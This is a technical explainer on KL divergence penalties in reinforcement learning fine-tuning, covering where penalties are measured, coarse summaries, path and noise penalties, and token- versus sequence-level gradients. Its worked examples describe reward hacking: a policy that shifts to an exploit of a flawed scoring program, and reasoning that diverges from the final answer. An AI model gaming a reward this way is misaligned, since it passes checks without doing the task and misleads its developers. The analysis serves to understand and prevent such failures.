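# When a Divergence Penalty Is Measured in a Space That Hides What the Reward Changes

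## What is a divergence penalty, and where is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models, image and video generators, and controllers for robots and simulated vehicles. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it is a probability distribution over outputs or actions. Developers subtract a divergence penalty from the score when the policy moves away from a *reference model*, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. To compute the penalty, they compare the two models on chosen variables, such as single tokens of text, whole responses, half-finished images, actions, or compressed features. These variables form the *measurement space*, and a change in the policy that doesn't affect them adds nothing to the penalty.

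### Why a reward comes with a penalty

The score is a *proxy reward*, an approximation of what the designers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of which answer is better. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from a checking program, which is not always safer than a reward model. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, used a language model to grade 14,601 automatically generated tasks. It judged that in 76% of them the checker was too weak, so a model could pass without finishing the task. Most of those tasks were repaired before the main training runs.

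Optimise a proxy hard enough and training turns up outputs that score well while the true goal gains nothing or loses. This is *reward hacking*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, lists what language models produce when optimisation goes off the rails: readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers, repeated text, switches of language, floods of special characters. The reference model seldom writes like that, and a reward model is more trustworthy on the ordinary sort of text that people judged when they supplied its training data. Hence the idea of rewarding the policy for its score and charging it for distance from the reference:

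$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is an output, $r(y)$ its reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The *penalty coefficient* β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. When β = 0, the formula reduces to the expected reward and no longer depends on the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to optimal control theory in the 2000s and credits Ziegler and colleagues (2019), and later Korbak and colleagues, with applying it to fine-tuning language models.

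The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average, over samples from one distribution, of the log ratio of its probability to the other's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. For example, suppose the reference is a coin that lands heads half the time, and the policy has moved to 90% heads. Heads contribute 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.529 and tails contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.161, for a total of 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. The objective uses the first direction, which averages over the policy's own samples, so the penalty is large when the policy favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces.

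The objective has an exact solution, which later arguments use repeatedly. Multiply each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms of the definition gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Put that into the objective, and the reference terms cancel:

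$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

In the coin example, let the reward be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The odds of heads under the optimum are then exp(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.455 the odds are 9 to 1, which is the 90% coin. Its objective is 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.368, or about 0.73, compared with 0.50 for staying at the reference and 0.68 for landing heads every time. At β = 0.1, the optimum lands heads more than 99.99% of the time.

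In the solution, outputs with equal reward keep the proportions they had in the reference model, so only differences in reward change those proportions. An output with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. This excludes few outputs in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a token's probability is usually above zero, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

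### How the models produce an output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which makes the penalty easy to estimate. Lambert's code samples a response from the policy, looks up the log-probability that each model gives to every token in it, subtracts, and adds up the differences. A developer can apply the penalty to each token or to the response as a whole (the two can push training in different directions), and can also leave tokens out. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains an agent to look up facts in a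 database. The text the database returns stays in the agent's context but does not count toward the penalty. This exclusion is sensible because the policy did not write that text, but it is also a choice of measurement space.

A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers with the shape of an image, or of a compressed version of one. Its network has learned from pictures with added noise to estimate the direction from a noisy array towards a clean one. The sampler takes a small step in that direction, in some versions adds a little fresh noise, and repeats, often for tens of steps, until an image is left. The arrays along the way are called *noised states*. The early ones fix little more than the layout and large areas of colour, while texture and small detail settle late. Video models treat a stack of frames similarly. A penalty can apply to the direction the network predicts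 at each step, the noised states at one noise level, the full sequence of steps, or the finished image. People look at the finished image, but the probability of producing it is hard to compute because many different sequences of steps can end in the same picture. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) uses a generator that makes its image in a single step, and its penalty adds up KL divergences over all noise levels.

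### One change, two measurements

Suppose half the coffees a café sells are regular and half are decaf, at the same price, and the receipts record only "coffee" and the price. A new barista starts pouring regular nine times out of ten. The divergence measured on the drinks is 0.368 nats, the same as for the coin. The divergence measured on the receipts is zero, even though customers now get more caffeine on average.

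The arithmetic behind this is general. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses an identity that splits the divergence between two models into a part visible in a summary of the output and a part hidden within it. Write $s$ for the summary (the receipt) and $y$ for the full output (the cup):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{outputs}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{summaries}) + \sum_s P(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{outputs given } s)$$

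Neither the visible part nor the hidden part can be negative, so a divergence computed on a summary can be anywhere from zero to the divergence on the full output. In the café example, the visible part is 0 and the hidden part is 0.368.

If the barista gets a bonus for every regular coffee, minus a penalty computed on the receipts, the share of regular coffees goes to 100%. Doubling β makes no difference because the penalty is zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) contains a small mathematical version, a model with several good answers and several bad ones. One of its two penalties compares only the total probability of bad answers with the reference total. It pulls that total back towards the reference but has no effect on how probability is spread among the good answers or among the bad ones.

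A *coarse penalty*, one computed on a summary of the text, can be reasonable because KL on the full text doesn't account for meaning. Moving from an even split between "hello" and "hi" to 90% "hi" gives a KL of 0.368 nats, and so does the same shift between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it. A developer might want to penalize changes in conduct but not changes in wording. A coarse penalty becomes a problem when the summary leaves out what the reward changes.

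A divergence penalty therefore has to measure what the reward changes, which is a separate requirement from being strong enough. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* works out a simplified case exactly, in which the generator collapses onto the one cluster of outputs that the reward favours whenever the penalty's coefficient is below a finite threshold. The penalty measures that collapse but the reward outweighs it, so a larger coefficient prevents it. In the barista example, no coefficient is large enough because the penalty doesn't measure what the reward changes. An unreliable reference model is a different problem, because a developer can measure the distance from it accurately but it is the wrong model to measure from.

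### How common the penalty is in 2025 and 2026

How common the penalty is depends on where the reward comes from. For RLHF, Lambert writes that a KL penalty to a reference model features in "most RLHF implementations as of 2026". For rewards from checking programs, many developers have dropped it. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of settings for reproducing published recipes, gives β = 0.001 for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and zero for three other well-known 2025 recipes, DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO. These coefficients are not directly comparable across recipes, because some average the divergence over the tokens of a response and others add it up. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, calls leaving the term out common practice and reports neither over-optimisation nor instability as a result. *GLM-5* (2026) removes it from reasoning training to speed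 up improvement, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) has no KL term in any of its five runs. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) has no reference model, and so no KL penalty, because two models did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

Others keep the penalty, often with a small coefficient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes it in the objective, varies its strength by subject, and notes that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *Clearing the FoG* uses a coefficient of 0.03. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. It supports this schedule with a comparison run without a penalty, in which the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off earlier than under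 the schedule. This result comes from one small model on one kind of task, and it is in some tension with the Olmo result.

RLHF also has exceptions. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends the penalty when RLHF training collapses early. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), removes the penalty from every stage, including RLHF.

Researchers who have compared runs with and without the penalty mostly describe a trade-off. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but gave much lower accuracy. *CARE-RFT* (2026) finds that the penalty preserves factual accuracy and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) but limits gains in reasoning, because it grows without bound on tokens to which the reference gives almost no probability. Lambert's textbook describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal,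 who found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its old tasks, with an R² of 0.96.

In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert says that the penalty for diverging from a reference model is disappearing from recipes for training agents that use tools over many turns. His examples are GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and Tmax. In Tmax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. These recipes instead limit how far the policy may move from the version of itself that generated the training samples. This limit stops sudden jumps, but many small steps can still carry the policy far from its starting point. Tmax ignores a training token when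 a divergence between the two versions exceeds 0.1. It computes that divergence in a space with only two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens combined, so a shift of probability among the other tokens does not count towards the limit.

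## When can a policy gain reward without paying the penalty?

A policy can gain reward without incurring a penalty when the reward assigns different values to outputs that the penalty treats as equal. The identity that splits a divergence into visible and hidden parts gives the size of that gain and shows what a developer has to check to rule it out.

### Two coefficients, one optimum

Write $x$ for an output and $T(x)$ for the summary on which the developer computes the penalty. Outputs with the same summary value $t$ form a group. A policy then makes two choices: which group to land in, with probability $\pi(t)$, and which output to produce there, with probability $\pi(x \mid t)$. The probability of $x$ is the product of the two, so its log ratio to the reference is a sum. Averaging that sum over the policy's samples gives the chain rule for KL, which is the identity behind the café's receipts.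 Now give the divergence between groups a coefficient $\beta_c$ (for coarse) and the divergence within groups a coefficient $\beta_f$ (for fine):

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta_c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref},T}) - \beta_f \sum_t \pi(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid t)\big)$$

Setting $\beta_c = \beta_f$ gives the ordinary full penalty, and setting $\beta_f = 0$ gives a purely coarse one. Mixtures of the two are common, even if developers don't intend them. For example, adding a coarse penalty with coefficient 0.75 to a full penalty with coefficient 0.25 gives $\beta_c = 1$ and $\beta_f = 0.25$.

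The solution comes from working outwards. Inside a single group the problem is the ordinary one, with a reward, a reference and a coefficient, so the earlier solution carries over with $\beta_f$ in place of β. The best achievable value in the group is

$$V(t) = \beta_f \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta_f} \,\big|\, t\big]$$

What remains is a choice among groups in which $V(t)$ plays the part of the reward. That is the ordinary problem again, with coefficient $\beta_c$:

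$$\pi^*(x \mid t) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid t)\,e^{r(x)/\beta_f}, \qquad \pi^*(t) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\,e^{V(t)/\beta_c}$$

For large $\beta_f$, $V(t)$ is close to the group's average reward under the reference model. As $\beta_f$ shrinks, $V(t)$ rises towards the highest reward in the group. If an output makes up a fraction $q$ of its group under the reference, producing it every time incurs a penalty of at most $\beta_f \ln(1/q)$, which goes to zero with $\beta_f$. In the limit, the policy always produces the highest-reward output in each group, however rare it was under the reference, provided the reference could produce it.

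### An exploit that shares a label with the honest answer

Suppose a model answers a programming task. Under the reference policy, 49.5% of its responses are honest solutions that get reward 1, 0.5% exploit a flaw in the scoring program and get reward 2, and the other 50% fail and get 0.

With a full penalty and β = 1, each probability is multiplied by $e^r$. The weights are 0.495 × 2.718 = 1.346 for the honest answer, 0.005 × 7.389 = 0.037 for the exploit, and 0.5 for the rest. They add up to 1.882, so the exploit remains rare, rising from 0.5% to 2.0% of outputs.

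Suppose instead that the developer computes the penalty on a label with two values, "solution" and "other", and that the exploit counts as a solution. Honest answers and exploits now share a group with reference probability 0.5. The penalty does not depend on how probability is divided within that group, so the optimal policy gives all of the group's probability to the exploit, and the group's value is 2. The group's odds against "other" are $e^2$ to 1, so the exploit makes up 88% of all outputs. The divergence on the label is 0.33 nats. The divergence within the group, which the label hides, is 0.881 × ln(1/0.01) = 4.06 nats, for a true total of 4.38. Under the full objective, this policy scores 1.76 − 4.38 = −2.62, while the untrained model scores 0.51.

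| Setting | Honest | Exploit | Other | Proxy reward | Penalty paid | Full KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Full penalty, β = 1 | 71% | 2% | 27% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| $\beta_c = 1$, $\beta_f = 0.25$ | 48% | 27% | 25% | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Label only, $\beta_c = 1$ | 0% | 88% | 12% | 1.76 | 0.33 | 4.38 |
| Label only, $\beta_c$ very large | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 2.30 |

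The last row shows that increasing the coefficient does not remove the exploit. A very large $\beta_c$ returns the share of solutions to its reference level, but every one of those solutions is an exploit. The penalty at the optimum is essentially zero because the policy's label distribution matches the reference's.

A small fine-grained penalty only partly suppresses the exploit. At $\beta_f = 0.25$, the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer are $e^4/99$, so it makes up about 36% of its group and 27% of all outputs. The exploit becomes more common than the honest answer once $\beta_f$ falls below $1/\ln 99$, or about 0.22. This threshold depends only on how rare the exploit was and how much extra reward it earns.

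### The condition for a safe summary

The coarse penalty is safe if the reward depends on $x$ only through $T(x)$, so that outputs with the same summary get the same reward. Then $V(t)$ equals that shared reward for any $\beta_f$, and the distribution over groups is the same as under a full penalty with coefficient $\beta_c$. Shifting probability within a group doesn't increase the reward. If some group contains two possible outputs with different rewards, lowering $\beta_f$ strictly raises $V(t)$ for that group, and the policy moves towards the higher-scoring output.

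That movement can be harmless, for instance if the reward only favors the better of two phrasings. But when the condition fails, the proxy reward alone determines what happens within each group, so the developer is relying on the proxy to be correct within groups.

If rewards within every group differ by at most δ, the policy can gain at most δ by moving probability between outputs in the same group, but a small δ does not limit how far its behaviour changes. If the exploit above had earned 1.001 instead of 2, a label-only penalty would still have let it replace every other output in its group and make up 73% of all outputs, for only 0.001 extra reward.

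The condition describes the optimum, but training can drift even when it holds. At $\beta_f = 0$ with equal rewards in a group, every way of dividing probability within the group is equally good, so the objective doesn't preserve the reference proportions. Any bias in the training algorithm will then affect those proportions.

### Good answers against bad answers

The model of good and bad answers in *Rate or Fate?* is a published example of this. A checker wrongly rejects good answers at one rate and wrongly accepts bad answers at another. Each rate is the same for every answer in its class, so the expected reward depends only on the class, and the safety condition holds for a summary that records only whether an answer is good or bad.

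The good answers lose their variety anyway. The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with their average. If $y_j$ is answer $j$'s share of the good answers, the paper derives

$$\dot{y}_j = \kappa\, y_j \Big(y_j - \sum_i y_i^2\Big)$$

where the dot means rate of change and κ is positive as long as the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones. With two good answers at 60% and 40%, the sum of squares is 0.52, so the commoner answer grows and the rarer one shrinks. Sampling explains it. The commoner answer turns up more often in the samples, so it receives more upward pushes. Under these equations the good answer that started with the highest probability eventually takes the whole class.

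The paper's two-class penalty, computed only on the totals, adds the same amount to the logit (the score before normalization) of every good answer, so the ratios among them stay where GRPO has put them. The full KL adds a restoring pull within the class:

$$\dot{y}_j = -\beta\, y_j \Big(\ln\frac{y_j}{y_j^{\mathrm{ref}}} - \mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, y^{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

If two good answers started with equal probability and now have 90% and 10%, the full KL penalty reduces the larger share at a rate of about 0.2β, while the two-class penalty doesn't change it.

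Unlike the two-class penalty, the full KL can increase the total probability of bad answers. Once the policy has concentrated its good-class probability on certain answers, its distribution within that class is far from the reference distribution, so putting probability on the class increases the penalty more. In the 90–10 case, the full KL raises the total probability of bad answers when that total is at its reference value and the bad answers are still in their reference proportions. A developer who doesn't mind which correct solution the model gives would lose accuracy in exchange for variety they don't need.

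The two-class penalty does limit the quantity it measures, the share of bad answers. When a checker accepts bad answers more often than good ones, GRPO without a penalty drives that share to 100%. Any positive penalty coefficient keeps it below 100%, though a small one may keep it only just below. These results all come from analysis. The paper's experiments trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with the penalty coefficient set to zero. They confirm the unpenalized prediction, with accuracy falling from nearly 13% to 0.16% under a checker slightly worse than chance, but they don't test the comparison between penalties.

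The model also assumes that the checker errs at random. A test suite that always accepts one particular wrong answer is worse. Rewards then differ among the bad answers, so the safety condition fails, and the reward itself creates an incentive to find the wrong answer that passes.

### Which way a misplaced penalty errs

Apply the same procedure to the samples of two models. It could be a classifier, a blur, or added random noise. Call the input $x$ and the result $w$. The divergence on the pair $(x, w)$ equals the divergence on $x$ alone, because the procedure treats both models alike and adds no difference of its own. Splitting the pair the other way round gives the divergence on $w$ plus an average divergence of $x$ given $w$, which cannot be negative. Therefore

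$$\mathrm{KL}(w) \le \mathrm{KL}(x)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) states it for a noisy channel, which must be the same for both distributions. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) gives a version for whole generation paths, in which discarding everything except the final state cannot make two models easier to tell apart.

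The inequality helps in choosing where to measure divergence. Generation follows a path from starting noise, through intermediate steps, to an output, from which one can compute features and then labels. A divergence measured on the noise or the path is at least as large as the output's divergence, and one measured on features or labels is at most as large. A small divergence on the noise or the path therefore guarantees that the outputs have changed little. A small divergence on features or labels does not guarantee this, but a large one proves that the outputs have changed a lot.

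An upstream penalty has to cover every component that training alters. If training changes an image generator's weights but not its starting noise, the divergence between the noise distributions is zero, no matter how much the images change. If a developer adds noise to finished images to compare models, that noise is downstream, even though the noised images look like the intermediate states a sampler passes through when it generates an image.

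What counts as the output depends on what the developer cares about. If that is a language model's conduct, the text is only a step toward the output, so a penalty on the text also penalizes rewording that leaves the conduct unchanged. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces KL with a distance that counts exchanging tokens of similar meaning as a smaller change, and reports higher win rates than KL penalties in summarization and dialogue. By the reasoning above, such a measure is only as safe as its notion of similarity. If it treats two tokens as near-synonyms but the reward differs between them, training can shift probability from one to the other with little penalty.

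### What overstating costs

Developers often measure divergence upstream of the final output because they have no practical alternative. For a diffusion model that designs crystals, *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) starts with a penalty on only the divergence between final structures, then replaces it with an upper bound, the divergence over the whole denoising path.

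The gap between the path divergence and the endpoint divergence can be modest or large. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies robot controllers that generate each action from noise in many steps, and it compares the two divergences on toy distributions. For mixtures of Gaussians in 2, 8 and 16 dimensions, the endpoint divergence was always at least about 40% of the path divergence. On a two-dimensional spiral-shaped "swiss roll", one setting gave 2.72 nats on the path and 0.63 at the endpoint. On a ring of eight clusters, the endpoint divergence fell from 2.25 to 0.87 nats as the path divergence rose from 2.38 to 2.89, so a developer watching only the path would have thought the endpoint divergence was rising. The path measure is still useful. The paper's method, which holds the path divergence to a fixed budget, succeeded on 68% of trials across 50 simulated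 tasks, against 46% for the strongest alternative.

In principle, the overstatement can disappear. If $x$ is the path and its summary $T(x)$ is the finished sample, a reward that depends only on the finished sample satisfies the safety condition. The optimal policy then keeps the reference's distribution of paths given the endpoint, so the hidden part of the divergence is zero. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives a result of this kind for image generators. It also points out that, away from the optimum, a path penalty counts changes in the sampling steps that don't affect the distribution of finished images.

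Starting noise works similarly. Suppose a frozen generator with no randomness of its own turns 200 equally likely noises into the earlier outputs: 99 give the honest answer, 1 gives the exploit and 100 give the rest. With a penalty on the noise and β = 1, the best policy multiplies each noise's probability by $e^r$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The exploit gets 2.0%, as with the full penalty on outputs, and the divergence is 0.12 nats whether measured on noises or outputs. Drawing all the honest answers from a single noise would add 3.3 nats to the noise divergence without changing the outputs, so the best policy doesn't do it. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, prove the general statement and build a training method on it. In their image tests with four sampling steps, fine-tuning the generator directly raised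 the target reward but sharply reduced variety and fidelity to the prompt. The noise policy kept more of both, but it also left the generator's weights unchanged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the penalty is placed.

Practical methods often penalize a further upper bound on the divergence. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) trains a network that nudges each starting noise in a direction likely to improve the image. The divergence of the nudged noise is intractable, so the paper penalizes the average squared length of the nudge, which it proves is an upper bound when suitably scaled. This bound can be very loose. In an even number of dimensions, nudges that rotate every noise by the same nonzero angle leave the Gaussian noise distribution unchanged, so the divergence is zero but the penalty is positive.

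The serious problem arises when the policy cannot reach the optimum because it does not control part of the path. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) analyses the usual arrangement, in which fine-tuning changes the sampling steps but not the distribution of starting noise. The policy then has to improve its results separately for each starting point, and cannot favour those that lead to better images. If the sampler adds no noise along the way, the starting noise fully determines the final image, and fine-tuning under this penalty has no effect.

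In a milder case that fits the running example, half of all starting noises lead the reference model to the honest answer 99% of the time and to the exploit 1% of the time, while the other half always lead to failure. The policy can't change how often it gets each kind of start, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta_c$ on the starts. At β = 1, it produces 48.7% honest answers, 1.3% exploits and 50% failures. Its reward is 0.51, compared with 0.75 under the output penalty.

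An overstated penalty is conservative at a fixed coefficient, but it may not be once someone tunes the coefficient to hit a reward target. A developer who sees the reward stall will probably lower β. At about β = 0.216, the reward returns to 0.75, but the exploit accounts for 25% of outputs, compared with 2% under the output penalty. Failures are still at 50%, so all of the regained reward comes from the exploit.

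*Adjoint Matching* fixes this by adding so much noise early in sampling that the finished image is independent of the starting point. Every starting point can then lead to the full range of outcomes, and the policy reaches the correct optimum. The paper proves that fine-tuning needs this "memoryless" schedule within its family of samplers, although the model can return to noiseless sampling afterwards. The required noise grows without limit towards the beginning of sampling, which makes the schedule numerically unstable. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) notes that practitioners use other schedules for that reason, and it calculates the resulting error exactly for Gaussian targets. When reward guidance steers sampling under any other schedule, the average output moves too little towards high reward and the spread of outputs stays too wide.

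A language model's reasoning is upstream of its answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without answer keys, where a response earns reward if its final answer agrees with the majority of samples. It argues that a KL penalty summed over all tokens encourages the policy to change only the answer, since changing the reasoning would be penalized at many steps. But changing only the answer probably doesn't minimize the total penalty. Suppose half of the reference model's reasoning leads to answer A and half to B, each 99% of the time. Making every response end in A by changing only the answer gives a KL divergence of 2.31 nats, because half the time the policy has to write A after reasoning that pointed to B. Shifting towards the reasoning that already led to A gives 0.69 nats. The argument may better describe what training finds first. If the update for a reasoning token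 ignores the divergence that the token causes later, it doesn't account for the smaller total penalty from changing the reasoning.

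## Do token-level and sequence-level penalties push a language model the same way?

Token-level and sequence-level penalties can push a language model differently. The divergence summed over tokens has the same expected value as the divergence between whole responses, so a training log can show the right number with either penalty. But training follows a gradient, and a common implementation leaves out how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. Other implementations change the direction of the KL, or cancel the penalty altogether, without changing the average value in the log.

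### Why the values agree

Write $\delta_t$ for the log ratio at token $t$, where $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and all the tokens before $t$:

$$\delta_t = \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the $\delta_t$. Averaging over responses that the policy writes gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{responses}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

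where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the text so far. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use this identity to treat a response either as one action or as a series of actions. It needs every token to count equally. With a discount factor below 1, which some reinforcement learning methods apply to later steps, the two views come apart.

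The average on the right is over text sampled from the policy, so changing the policy changes that text and, with it, the later $\mathrm{KL}_t$ terms. A token-level penalty omits this effect.

### How the gradients differ

Let $f(y)$ be any quantity that depends on both the response and the policy. The gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla f(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)]$$

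The first part is the change in $f$ for a fixed response, and the second comes from responses becoming more or less likely. If $f$ is the log ratio of the whole response, then $\nabla f = \nabla \ln \pi(y)$, which averages to zero because probabilities always add up to one. Only the second part is left, and it multiplies the sum of all the log ratios by the sum of all the token gradients. A token cannot affect the log ratios before it, and those products also average to zero. The sequence-level gradient is therefore

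$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \delta_s\Big)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

The token-level gradient differentiates each $\mathrm{KL}_t$ while holding the preceding text fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives both the token-level and sequence-level gradients and describes the token-level one as a partial gradient.

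A two-token response shows the difference. The first token opens branch A or branch B. The policy picks B with probability $p$, and the reference model picks it with probability 0.1. After A, the two models agree. After B, the policy always writes a token that the reference would write 13.5% of the time, which adds ln(1/0.135) = 2 nats. The total is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{0.1} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{0.9} + 2p$$

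and its derivative is $\ln(p/(1-p)) + \ln 9 + 2$. At $p = 0.1$ the two logarithms cancel. The sequence-level gradient is 2, so the penalty makes branch B rarer. The token-level gradient lacks the final 2, so it is 0 and the penalty leaves $p$ alone. It still acts on the second token, which it pulls back towards the reference distribution.

Now suppose the policy learns both tokens and receives a reward of 4 for B followed by the unusual token and 0 for anything else. The reference model writes that response 1.4% of the time. With β = 1, the sequence-level optimum writes it 43% of the time. Training with the token-level gradient settles at 72%, because the first token's update includes the later reward but not the later divergence. The full objective is 0.55 at the sequence-level optimum and 0.33 where token-level training settles.

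Unlike the barista's receipts, this penalty measures the full divergence, so a larger coefficient helps. At β = 2, the probability of the rewarded response falls to 13% under the token-level gradient and 9% under the sequence-level one.

The same omission affects reasoning. In the earlier case, half of the reference model's reasoning leads to answer A and half to B. If the policy has learned to write A every time, doing so after reasoning that supports B adds 4.6 nats to the penalty, compared with 0.01 nats after reasoning that supports A. The sequence-level gradient therefore strongly favours reasoning that supports A. The token-level gradient for the reasoning is zero while the split is still even. The reward doesn't change the reasoning either, because every response now earns the same reward, so the policy can keep arguing for B and then answering A.

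### What differentiating an estimate minimizes

An exact $\mathrm{KL}_t$ requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens according to Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*. Most software instead estimates it from the one token that the policy sampled. Three estimates are in common use, all from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. With $w = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, they are

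$$k_1 = -\ln w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \ln w$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true KL. $k_3$ is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than $k_1$. The average of $k_2$ differs from the true KL, but only slightly when the models are close.

An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. If a developer adds the estimate to the training loss, the software differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed. That gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]$ and omits the part that comes from changing which tokens the policy samples. For the coin from earlier, with a fair reference and a policy that lands heads 90% of the time, the true gradient of the KL with respect to the probability of heads is ln 9, or about 2.20.

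| Estimate | Heads | Tails | Average | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.20 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

In the loss, $k_1$ has no effect on average and only adds noise. $k_2$ has exactly the intended gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. $k_3$ has the gradient of the opposite KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the reference model's samples instead of the policy's. Tang and Munos prove all three results and add that in a long response, $k_3$ in the loss doesn't match even a partial gradient of the opposite KL between whole responses, because the preceding text still comes from the policy.

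When the policy is near the reference, the direction of the KL penalty hardly matters. At 60% heads, the intended gradient is 0.405 and the opposite one is 0.417. Further away, the direction can matter a lot, particularly for rare behaviour that the reward favours. The opposite KL penalizes the policy for dropping what the reference model writes and does little to discourage adding new behaviour.

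In the programming task from earlier, with β = 1, the intended KL let the exploit rise only from 0.5% to 2% of outputs. Under the opposite KL, the best policy gives each output the probability $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Here λ is 2.019, and the exploit rises to 27%. The opposite KL compares full outputs, so it measures every change in their probabilities, but it penalizes a rare output much less for becoming common.

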